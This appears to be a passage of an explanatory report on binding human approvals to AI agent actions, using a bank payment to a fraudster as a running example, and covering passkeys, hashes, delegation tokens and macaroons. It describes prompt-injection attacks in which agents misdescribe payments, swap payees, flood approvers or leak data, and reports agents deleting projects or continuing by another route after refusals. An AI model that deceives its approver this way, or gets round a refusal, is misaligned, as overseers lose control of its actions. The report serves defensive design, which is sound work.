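The binding message was originally meant only to show users which device had sent a request to their phone. For example, a petrol pump and the driver's phone both display the code "W4SCT", so the driver knows the request came from that pump. But if the accounts agent requests approval while the manager is at home and not looking at the agent's screen, she has nothing to compare the code with.

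Developers have therefore started using the field to describe the action. In the sample code in Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, the client composes a question from the tool call's arguments. ConnectID (2026), an Australian identity scheme, makes the field mandatory and requires it to contain a readable statement of purpose. A description is much more useful than a code, but it comes from the client. If the model can influence the text, the phone may show "Printer, as discussed" for a payment to a fraudster. CIBA lets clients sign their requests, but the signature only establishes which client sent the text, not whether the text is true.

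Kodathala and colleagues estimated how much it matters who writes the description shown to the approver. They took 609 pairs of a user's task and an injected attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and had the agent claim to be doing the user's task while it requested the attacker's action. A simulated approver compared the displayed action with the task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote the description, compared with 3% when a gateway outside the agent's control generated it from the actual tool call. The attacks that still succeeded with the gateway all used actions that the policy allowed without approval.

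That improvement disappeared for a simulated approver that believed the agent's explanation whenever it was on the screen. The attacks succeeded 54% of the time under both designs, and the rate fell to 5% only when the researchers removed the explanation. Since the approvers were programs with fixed behaviour, these figures don't predict how often people would be fooled. They are still a good reason to generate the approval screen from the payment itself, and to hide the agent's commentary or at least label it as untrusted. The screen also has to show the whole action clearly, including every recipient and any invisible characters, because an attacker can exploit anything it omits or displays ambiguously.

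### Signing with a passkey

A passkey lets the bank check the manager's approval for itself. It is a pair of cryptographic keys, with the private key on her device and the matching public key at the bank. To ask for approval, the bank sends a new, unpredictable challenge. The manager unlocks the private key with a fingerprint or PIN, and the device signs the challenge along with the web address of the site requesting the signature. The bank verifies the signature with the public key. A copied signature won't work for a later request, because the challenge will be different.

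Normally the challenge is a random number, and the signature only logs someone in. But if the bank calculates the challenge from the details of a payment, the same signature covers the payment too. *Agent Authenticator* uses this technique and notes that it works with existing passkey devices without modification. Its messages show whether an agent is acting within its general mandate or a human has approved the specific action. A message that claims human approval must include the approver's passkey signature, so an agent can't give itself that approval.

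The display is the weak point, because a passkey device signs the challenge without showing it and the manager sees only what the web page or program shows her. embesozzi describes a framework in which the approval prompt appears inside the command line or AI assistant the person already uses. This is convenient, and the agent still can't forge the signature. But if malicious code controls that window, it can show her one payment and have her sign another.

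Kodathala and colleagues found no measurable benefit from moving the prompt to a phone. In their experiments, a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own machine matched the phone in 137 of 140 combinations of scenario and approver, and the other three differed because of an unrelated feature. The experimental design largely determined this result, because none of the simulated attacks tampered with the machine's display. The phone is worth using if the agent might take over the computer it runs on, or if the bank may later have to prove the approval to someone else.

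### Tying the approval to one payment

Action binding relies on a hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Any change to the data changes the fingerprint, and functions such as SHA-256 make it infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint.

Before hashing the payment, the bank has to write it in a fixed form. Two records of the same payment can list the amount and currency in a different order, which changes the hash. A published standard, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, fixes the order and spacing. It doesn't standardize different ways of writing the same value as text, so "4800" and "4800.00" would still produce different hashes unless the bank also fixes how to write amounts. *CAVA* (2026) argues more generally that if a decision covers only the raw text of an action, another wording with the same effect may evade it. For example, if the manager refuses a payment, the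 agent might resubmit it in a slightly different format, and the bank would treat it as new.

Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, sets out a scheme in which the approver signs a hash of the action together with other details. A simplified version for the bank would be:

payment hash = SHA-256(payment in fixed form)

challenge = SHA-256(payment hash, bank's address, approver, one-time number, expiry time)

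Including the bank's address stops the agent from using the approval at the firm's other bank. The one-time number limits the approval to a single use, and the expiry time, 15 minutes after issue in Schrock's example, ensures that it is recent.

Say that the manager phones the supplier and learns that it has not changed banks. She tells the agent to use the old account, which ends in 7731. The bank now does the following:

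1. It writes out the corrected payment, including the full account number, and computes its hash, A.
2. It generates the one-time number and the expiry time, and computes the challenge.
3. The manager's phone shows the payment from the same record that the bank hashed. She approves, and her passkey signs the challenge.
4. The agent's client submits the payment with the approval. The bank checks the signature, the address and the expiry time, and that nobody has used the one-time number.
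5. The bank hashes the payment it is about to make. If the result is A, it marks the approval as used and sends the money.

Before step 4, however, the agent rereads the fraudulent invoice and changes the account back to the one on it, which ends in 0962. The amount and the supplier's name are the same, but the hash is now B, so the bank refuses. Other changes have different results:

| What happens | Hash at step 5 | Result |
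|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | A | The bank pays the supplier |
| The agent substitutes the fraudster's account | B | The bank refuses |
| The agent submits the approved payment twice | A | The bank pays only once |
| The approval names an address-book entry, and the account stored there changes | A | The bank pays the fraudster |
| The manager approves the fraudster's account in the first place | A | The bank pays the fraudster |

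If the hash covers only the address-book entry "supplier 118", it stays the same when somebody changes that entry's account number, so the bank needs to look up the account before hashing. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the identity company ChainIT, gives an ordinary business example of this failure, in which a wire goes to a beneficiary account that was changed after someone approved the invoice. The paper's digest includes the destination as well as the payee. The scheme in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) goes further and cancels the approval if the target, the value or the relevant state of the system has changed.

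A service can also store the requested action when it issues the challenge and execute the stored copy after approval, so it doesn't have to trust the agent to resubmit the payment correctly. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that works this way. If the agent sends different arguments, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. In their scripted trials, substituting an action or replaying an approval worked every time against a design that approved only the session, but never against the gateway.

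Binding of this quality is not yet standard in toolkits for building agents. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits and could measure binding in eight. In four of those, the action could be changed after it was approved but before it ran. In several toolkits, restoring an earlier saved state could also let one approval run an action twice, because the approval had no one-time number of its own. Developers can add these protections, but the default approval button doesn't include them.

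The manager could shut off the agent between the approval and the payment. *HGC* (2026) therefore separates approving an action from sending it. Just before sending, the enforcement point checks the agent's authority and the approval again, then permanently uses up a one-time right to send the request. If the system crashes at that point, the bank may not know whether the payment went out. It should find out before trying again, because a missed payment is usually easier to fix than a double payment.

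### The European rule for payments

Payment law tied approval to a specific transaction well before AI agents became common. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires "dynamic linking" when a bank applies strong customer authentication to a remote electronic payment. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate it. The bank may accept each code only once, and must protect what the payer sees while authenticating from tampering.

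The regulation does not require a particular technology. Its recitals (Official Journal of the European Union, 2018) list one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options, so an approval signed with a passkey could qualify.

It isn't entirely clear whether a new account number counts as a new payee. According to the European Banking Authority's *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the regulation doesn't specify how to identify the payee, though the bank can use the international account number (IBAN). The code may include part of the IBAN or none of it, as long as changing the payee still invalidates the code. The Authority has also said that the payer's device doesn't have to compute the code, so a bank could keep the payment in its own records and link the code to that record, much as the gateway keeps a stored copy. For the €4,800 payment, the bank should treat the account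 number as part of the payee's identity.

Dynamic linking also allows one code to cover a batch of payments, which reduces interruptions. The manager could approve twelve €200 invoices at once, with a code specific to the €2,400 total and the twelve payees. Read literally, this requirement wouldn't stop an agent from shifting money between payees on the list while keeping the total the same. Linking the code to a hash of every line in the batch would prevent that.

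An amount and a payee are not enough to describe many of the actions agents take. When someone approves an email, the harmful part might be an extra recipient or a sentence in the body. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen that showed only the payee and the amount, while the gateway still bound every argument. A simulated approver that read only the most prominent fields let through 20% of attacks with that screen and 6% with the full one. The hash was equally strict in both cases, but it can't catch a detail that was already wrong when the approver signed and that the screen never showed.

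### What a valid approval proves

Once the bank has verified the approval, it can reasonably conclude that this person approved this action at this time. It has a separate basis for identifying the person, the action and the time.

"This person" means whoever can use a key that the bank has registered under the manager's name. If somebody else registered the key, or can unlock her phone, the signature looks the same. Schrock relies on the directory that enrols approvers to link each key to a person. The hash identifies "this action", and the one-time number mostly establishes "this time". Nobody could have signed that number before the bank generated it, so the signature was made between then and when the bank received it. A timestamp from the phone would be weaker evidence because the phone's clock could be wrong.

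Kodathala and colleagues checked their gateway with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol across an unlimited number of sessions. Tamarin proved that the gateway executes an action at most once per approval. It also proved that the human approved the action first, but only under three assumptions: that the person decides from the trusted details and ignores the agent's explanation, that only the holder of the device can register the first passkey, and that the approval page accurately shows what the device will sign. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. In the attack that relies on the agent's explanation, the agent writes that it is sending 5 to Alice, but the payment sends 500 to an attacker. The approver believes the explanation and signs. The signature covers the 500, so the bank has valid evidence that the approver authorized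 a payment they never meant to make.

The signature also doesn't prove that the approver had the right to decide. Suppose the firm's rules let the manager approve up to €2,000 and require a director above that. Her signature on the €4,800 payment is genuine, but the bank still has to look up her limit. Schrock's signed record includes a hash of the policy in force, so an approval given under an old limit can't satisfy a new rule. Schrock also says the record doesn't establish that the approver understood the action, or that the action is legal or safe.

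### Choosing the approver

In CIBA, the client sends a hint that identifies the person to ask for approval. This is harmless at a petrol pump, where the customer is standing next to it, but an agent under an attacker's influence could name a colleague who approves every request. The authorization server must check that the hint identifies a valid user, but the specification doesn't require it to check that this user is the right person to approve the payment. The bank should therefore choose the approver from its own records of who may authorize which payments.

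Schrock's scheme takes the list of approvers from a policy and forbids whoever proposed an action from approving it. If the policy requires several approvers, all their signatures must contain the same random value for that attempt, so nobody can assemble a quorum from approvals given on different occasions. Blackburn and colleagues similarly require approval from a person with independent authority when an agent goes beyond its limits, for example by paying a new payee.

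Adding a second approver can make the check stricter or looser, depending on whether the bank requires both approvals or only one. Suppose each of two people wrongly approves 5% of unauthorized payments and wrongly refuses 5% of legitimate ones, and their errors are independent. If either person's approval is enough, the miss rate rises to 9.75%. If the bank needs both, the miss rate falls to 0.25%, but the false-block rate rises to 9.75%. The errors probably won't be independent when both people are looking at the same convincing invoice, so requiring both approvals will reduce the miss rate by less than this.

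### Repeated requests and unanswered ones

An agent can ask again after a refusal, so an attacker could repeat a request in the hope that the manager eventually taps "approve" to stop her phone buzzing. CIBA has an optional defence, a secret user code that the client must get from the user before it can send a request to the phone. This doesn't suit agents well, because the client is not allowed to store the code and the manager would have to supply it every time, which she can't do while asleep. If she gave it to the agent in advance, the agent could start any number of requests.

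Limits on the number of requests are more practical. The gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built allows one pending request per session and three per user, merges identical retries, and locks out a requester after three refusals. In tests with a simulated approver that sometimes missed details, flooding the approver with requests succeeded every time without the limits and 45% to 60% of the time with them, though the exact figures depend on assumed error rates. They could measure flooding in seven existing toolkits. None of the seven limited requests within a run, and in five of them a single model turn could create 20 pending approvals.

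The gateway can also reduce interruptions by letting the approver tick "allow similar", which permits later actions within fixed bounds. This makes a careless first approval more dangerous. In a scenario where the attacker tried to redirect an action to a new recipient, the option cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero against a simulated approver that read the main fields. Against one that approved without reading 30% of the time, it raised the rate from 30% to 70%, because one careless tap also approved the later actions.

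Often the manager won't reply. CIBA uses separate error codes for a refusal (`access_denied`) and a request that ran out of time (`expired_token`), and the client should treat them differently. After a refusal, the payment should stop. If the client could then ask a deputy, an agent could keep asking until someone agreed. After a time-out, nobody has decided, so the bank can reasonably ask a deputy with authority to approve, or ask the manager again in the morning.

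The time limit must account for two periods: how long the question can wait and how long the answer remains usable. If a request arrives at three in the morning, a single 15-minute limit expires long before the manager wakes up. An eight-hour limit would give her time to respond, but if she approved at once, her approval would remain valid until eleven, even if the supplier phoned at nine to report a stolen mailbox. The bank can instead hold the payment overnight and generate the challenge only when she opens the request. The request can then wait until she is available, and her approval still expires 15 minutes after the bank issues the challenge.

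## How well people judge the requests they are asked to approve

When the manager approves the €4,800 payment with her passkey, the bank can verify that the approval came from her. The more often she would also approve a fraudulent payment, the less her approval should reassure the bank.

Most of the evidence on how well people judge approval requests comes from users of coding agents, which ask for approval often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 asked users to approve actions while the agent worked. A single instruction to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can produce dozens of these prompts. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that happens when people have to approve many requests.

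### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment measuring how often people catch a dangerous request. The company hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

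Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The reviewer stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that the reviewer had allowed, so they caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%, because the testers approved almost everything.

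These numbers warrant caution. Anthropic sells the automated reviewer and published the study to explain why it was making that reviewer the default. The testers may have been less careful than developers at work because their own projects were not at risk, although knowing about the evaluation could have made them more careful. The experiment compared decisions only on dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the automated reviewer would block safe ones. People who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts, so they could account for some of the decline unless the experimenters randomized where the dangerous command appeared.

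In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that people are also bad at noticing when an agent is working against them. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents they had compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV manipulated an agent's ranking of job candidates. The researchers then asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Only 8.6% noticed a problem when the sole warning was a disclaimer at the start, compared with 20% when a reminder appeared beside every response and 25% when an alert stopped the work if the agent's output was suspicious.

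These participants were not approving individual actions, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's. But an alert that interrupts the work is fairly close to a step-up challenge, and three quarters of the group given that alert still reported nothing odd. Technical specialists did slightly worse than other participants under all three kinds of warning.

### What an approval proves

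Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported earlier. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so 97% is a reasonable guess at the pass rate for good actions. The experiment gives a pass rate of 86.4% for dangerous ones. These rates come from different groups of people, so the result is only illustrative:

likelihood ratio = 0.97 ÷ 0.864 ≈ 1.12

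Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests, of which 1% are dangerous. Its users approve 9,603 of the 9,900 good requests and about 86 of the 100 dangerous ones. Dangerous requests then make up about 0.89% of the approved requests, down from 1% of all requests. If users block only 5% of the dangerous requests, as they do late in a session, the share falls only to 0.98%.

A refusal is more informative in this example, but most refusals still stop something harmless. Users refuse about 311 requests, of which about 14 (4.4%) are dangerous.

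The approvals are weak evidence because people approved the dangerous command almost as readily as everything else.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line program had written a rule allowing some shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. User review was a factor in 105 of them, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without approval. In one case, a user switched off delete protection so an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. People choose which incidents to publish, so these reports are better evidence of how approval fails than of how often it fails.

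Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without an explicit request in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those that used the automated reviewer.

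The difference is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. Flagging more harmless sessions in one mode would lower its percentage even if the agents caused just as much harm. Neither figure is an estimate of how often serious harm occurs in ordinary use.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests, which suggests that people don't approve everything out of habit. But a developer can reject a plan because it is clumsy, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger. A plan can also leave out important details. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. But the manager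 could approve a plan to pay the supplier's latest invoice without ever seeing the fraudster's account number.

### Commands that hide what they do

Sometimes a person reads the prompt carefully and still can't tell what will happen. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts in 31 of their incident reports. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever is in that file. Prompts can also give too much detail. When a user asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt displayed a dense shell script that checked for the file, made the change and searched for the result.

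The same command can also have different effects in different workspaces. In an example from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an agent proposes `make clean && make` in two workspaces to delete the old build files and recompile the program. Instructions stored in each workspace determine what the command deletes, so two approval prompts with identical text may deserve different answers.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people depend on visible signs of trouble. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and passed those checks despite containing a defect in the other two. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but found and fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%).

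Participants were also usually confident when they were wrong. In 34 of the 43 cases where a hidden defect survived, the participant rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Asking an approver "Are you sure?" would have caught few of these mistakes. Time spent was a better sign. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

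A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect, though these groups are small. Skill mattered more here than in the study of compromised agents. Advanced Python programmers resolved 57% of the hidden defects, and beginners resolved 17%. A skilled reviewer could find these defects by reading or testing the code, but an approval prompt often gives the reviewer nothing comparable to examine.

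### Four approval screens

Approvers might judge requests better with more evidence, especially when the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor.

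Nothing in that request looks wrong, because the user has allowed the agent to send files to this auditor and the file name is ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. Action binding doesn't prevent it, since an approval tied to the exact file would still release the wrong data.

They compared four approval screens in an experiment with 80 volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every participant judged six legitimate requests and six unsafe ones, making 960 decisions in all:

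- The conventional screen gave a short description of the action.
- The detailed screen added the exact values the agent would send to the tool, such as the file and the recipient.
- The log screen added the user's original restriction and a full list of events in time order.
- The consequence screen had the same facts as the log, but linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

In the invoice example, the consequence screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The participant had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

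| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Likelihood ratio | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
| Consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 3.6 | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. They approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests with the conventional screen, 39 with the log, and 29 with the consequence screen, which organized the same information as the log around the request's consequence. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence screen than with the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The consequence screen may therefore have made no difference to unsafe approvals compared with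 the log, although it probably saved some time.

The absolute percentages probably overstate how well people judge requests in everyday use. Half of the requests were unsafe, and reviewing them was the participants' only job. Someone who sees one bad request a month, in the middle of other work, will probably be less alert. Even with the conventional screen, participants refused 45% of unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment.

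If 1% of 10,000 requests were dangerous, the rates in the table imply that reviewers who switched from the conventional screen to the consequence screen would stop about 31 more dangerous actions but refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. They would also spend an extra 47 hours if each decision took the median time. A company could accept these refusals and delays for a small number of challenged payments, but hardly for every command a coding agent runs.

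The consequence screen did not help participants catch violations that depended on a chain of several steps. They approved 7 of 30 such requests with the screen, the same number as with the log. The screen relies on a monitor that records which files the agent made from which sources. In a separate test, the monitor flagged 107 of 120 violations, so some real screens would omit the fact that reveals the violation. Participants saw only correct statements, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed a wrong one.

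A polished summary could make a request harder to judge. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display of an agent's work increased people's confidence, especially when they were wrong. The prominent green ticks it used to mark requirements as checked may have reassured people even when the check was mistaken.

### Rules that people write in advance

If people judge badly when prompts keep interrupting them, they might do better by deciding beforehand what to allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading the user's private messages.

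One group approved or refused every action. A second group approved or refused only the actions that a model escalated to them. A third group first chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information.

People who wrote rules blocked the smallest share of overreaching actions, 97 of 245 (40%), compared with 60% for people who judged every action and 54% for people who saw only the actions escalated by automated review. After adjustment, the rule writers trailed the group that judged every action by 20.1 percentage points (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Their gap from the automated-review group was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan first assigned participants at random, then recruited more people for the rule-writing group only. Among the 94 participants from the randomized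 phase, the rule writers trailed the group that judged every action by 25 points, so the later recruits don't explain the gap.

The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions, whereas the people who judged every action approved 40%. Only 15 overreaching actions ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

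Some of this difference could arise because people who wrote a "never" rule no longer saw prompts in that category, which left more permissive people to answer them. But that can't explain the spending results, where 31 of 35 participants chose "ask". Of those 31, 19 approved an unrequested $25 airport lounge pass, compared with 11 of the 34 people who judged every action. Even if the other four had all refused, the approval rate would have been 54%, compared with 32%. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already protected themselves, but the study can't show this.

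Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Someone who reads a clear offer of $12 travel insurance may decide they want it, and their approval then authorizes the purchase even though it wasn't part of the original task. Because the participants were spending imaginary money, it is hard to know how many of these approvals they would have stood by.

Participants' answers changed during the exercise. Before it began, they said how they would want the agent to handle several examples. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" to an example was later asked to approve the matching overreaching action, and they approved 24 of them. A standing "never" rule would have stopped all 24. Such rules blocked 31 overreaching actions in the study, but also blocked 11 actions that the tasks required.

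### Habit, pressure and repeated requests

Practitioners describe many of the same problems. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use coding agents and then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share who have become less careful is probably higher, because people tend to overestimate their own care.

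One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using a faster tool. Another said that with a three-hour deadline, they would ship the generated code once it passed a test, without reading any of it. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. If the manager approves twelve small invoices in a hurry, the bank shouldn't infer that she wants the thirteenth to go through automatically.

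Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner was using Codex in a mode that should have asked for permission. After several refusals, the agent stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another method, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether that method respected the refusals.

An agent that looks for an alternative after a refusal is often doing what its user wants. If the manager refuses to let the accounts agent read a confidential file, she may be glad if it finishes the job without the file. But if she refuses the €4,800 payment because the receiving account looks fraudulent, she doesn't want the agent to send the same money in ten instalments. A "deny" button doesn't distinguish between these cases. The approval screen could let her choose between refusing this payment and blocking all payments to that account, and the bank could then apply her choice to later requests however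 the agent words them.

### The requests that people judge well

People can distinguish between actions when the request describes a consequence they understand. In Yan's study, the people who judged every action approved 94% of the necessary ones and 40% of the overreaching ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. Among the overreaching actions, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let the agent post publicly that they were travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved.

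People also do better when evidence of a problem is in the request itself. With Hossain and colleagues' consequence screen, participants approved 18% of unsafe requests whose problem was visible in the proposed action and 28% of those whose problem depended on earlier steps. These groups are small, but the log screen produced a similar gap.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they examine requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Yet most of Anthropic's testers approved a clearly dangerous command when it arrived among routine ones. Intending to examine serious requests closely probably isn't enough unless the service also keeps them rare and makes them look different from the rest.

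Wang and colleagues argue that people must stay involved because some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. This is the best argument for asking a person, and it applies to the manager, who knows whether she ordered a printer. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

The manager is much less able to judge whether an account number belongs to her supplier, since a fraudster's number looks like any other. The bank can help by telling her that the firm has always paid this supplier at an account ending in 7731, and that this payment would go to one ending in 0962. She then has a reason to phone the supplier, on a number that didn't come from the invoice. She is more likely to make that call if the bank hasn't already asked her to approve twelve €200 invoices that morning.

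## Proof of delegated authority

The manager would get fewer approval requests if the accounts agent could prove what she has already approved. She has told it to pay one supplier's invoices up to €500 each. If the bank could verify that instruction itself, the agent could answer a challenge about a €480 invoice at three in the morning without waking her, and the bank would know to refuse an invoice for €4,800.

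A manager who delegates payments to an agent accepts a whole class of them before seeing any, rather than judging each one as she does when she taps "approve" on her phone. Proof of delegation can therefore show that a payment belongs to a class she accepted, but not that she wants that particular payment.

### Naming both the manager and the agent

An agent that simply borrows the manager's token looks to the bank exactly like the manager. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, call this impersonation. They distinguish it from delegation, in which the agent keeps its own identity and acts as her representative. Their standard, RFC 8693, lets a client trade the tokens it holds for a new one that names both parties:

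1. The client sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the manager, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. It can also name the service and the scopes it wants.
2. The server validates both tokens and checks whether this agent may act for this manager. Her token can help settle the question with a field called `may_act`, which names a party that may act for her.
3. The server issues a new token. Its `sub` field names the manager and its `act` field names the agent.

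The bank can then treat the manager and the agent differently, for example by letting only the manager add payees. However, the authorization server determines whether the token names both parties, and a client that sends no actor token can get only an impersonation token. If a token has no `act` field, the bank can't conclude that a person made the request.

The new token also still expresses its limits as scopes, so it can't show that the manager capped payments at €500.

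### Writing the limit into the token

*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) defines an OAuth extension that can describe one exact payment in a field called `authorization_details`. The authorization server uses this description to ask for the user's consent and makes the approved version available to the resource server, which enforces it.

The same field can hold a standing limit. The bank could define a permission type called `supplier_payment`, with a maximum amount and an account number, and the manager could approve one capped at €500. The authorization server must reject any request that contains a field it doesn't recognize. Otherwise, a server that didn't recognize "maximum" could silently ignore it and turn a limited permission into an unlimited one.

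When the bank challenges a payment, the client requests a token from the authorization server to cover it. If the manager's existing grant covers the payment, the server can issue the token without contacting her. Otherwise, it has to request her consent.

The server therefore has to work out whether the new request asks for more than she granted, and Lodderstedt and colleagues say there is no standard way to do this. The answer depends on what each field means. Permission for €500 covers a payment of €480 if the amount is a maximum, but not if it is the exact amount of one transfer. A shorter list of allowed payees gives the agent less authority, but a shorter list of forbidden payees gives it more. Each bank has to write these comparison rules itself, and a mistake could give the agent authority that the manager never granted.

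### Macaroons: limits that a holder can only tighten

Both standards rely on the authorization server to issue a narrower token. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) describes a credential that any holder can narrow without contacting a server.

The construction uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Anyone with the key can calculate the code, but it is infeasible to forge the code without the key or to recover the key from the code.

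The bank starts with a secret key, *K*, and an identifier for the credential. The manager's software then adds two restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats:

sig₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

sig₁ = HMAC(sig₀, "expires 31 December")

sig₂ = HMAC(sig₁, "amount ≤ €500")

Each signature is the key for the next one. The agent receives the identifier, the text of both restrictions and sig₂, but not *K*, sig₀ or sig₁. When the agent presents the credential, the bank recalculates the chain from *K* and compares the result with sig₂. It then checks that the payment meets every restriction.

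The agent might try to change its limit in several ways:

- If it deletes "amount ≤ €500", the bank's calculation ends at sig₁. The agent would have to present sig₁, which it has never seen and can't recover from sig₂.
- If it changes €500 to €5,000, the bank calculates a different final signature and rejects the credential.
- If it adds "amount ≤ €5,000", the signature is valid, but the old restriction still applies, so the limit remains €500.
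- If it adds "amount ≤ €200", it gets a valid credential with a lower limit, which it can pass to a sub-agent.

This is attenuation, the rule that whoever passes on authority may narrow it but never widen it. Here the mathematics enforces the rule, and the bank doesn't need to know that the sub-agent exists. The manager's software must keep sig₁ secret, though, because anyone who has it can make a credential without the €500 limit.

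López-Alt (2013) formally defined macaroon security and studied several constructions in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. According to Birgisson and colleagues, her proofs showed that this version must use authenticated encryption, which also detects tampering, for some of the data in the more complex restrictions described below.

Only the bank can verify a macaroon of this kind, because verification requires *K*, and anyone who has *K* can also rewrite the restrictions. An auditor or a second bank would need a variant based on public keys. In slides on using macaroons with OAuth, Madden (2024) lists the lack of a standard as a reason not to adopt them.

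### A step-up challenge inside the credential

A macaroon can also contain a third-party restriction, which in effect builds a step-up challenge into the credential. The bank can't check this restriction alone, so the credential is valid only with a proof from someone else, such as a service that asks the manager for approval.

To add a third-party caveat to a macaroon, the manager's software picks a random key, *R*. It encrypts one copy of *R* for the approval service, together with the condition "the manager approves this payment". It encrypts another copy for the bank, using the macaroon's current signature as the encryption key. The software then adds both encrypted copies to the macaroon and calculates the next signature over them. The agent can't read either copy, but the bank can read its own because it can recalculate every signature in the chain.

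If the manager approves, the approval service uses *R* to make a second macaroon, called a discharge, and can add restrictions of its own. The bank recovers *R* and uses it to check that the discharge is genuine. The bank doesn't need a prior relationship with the approval service.

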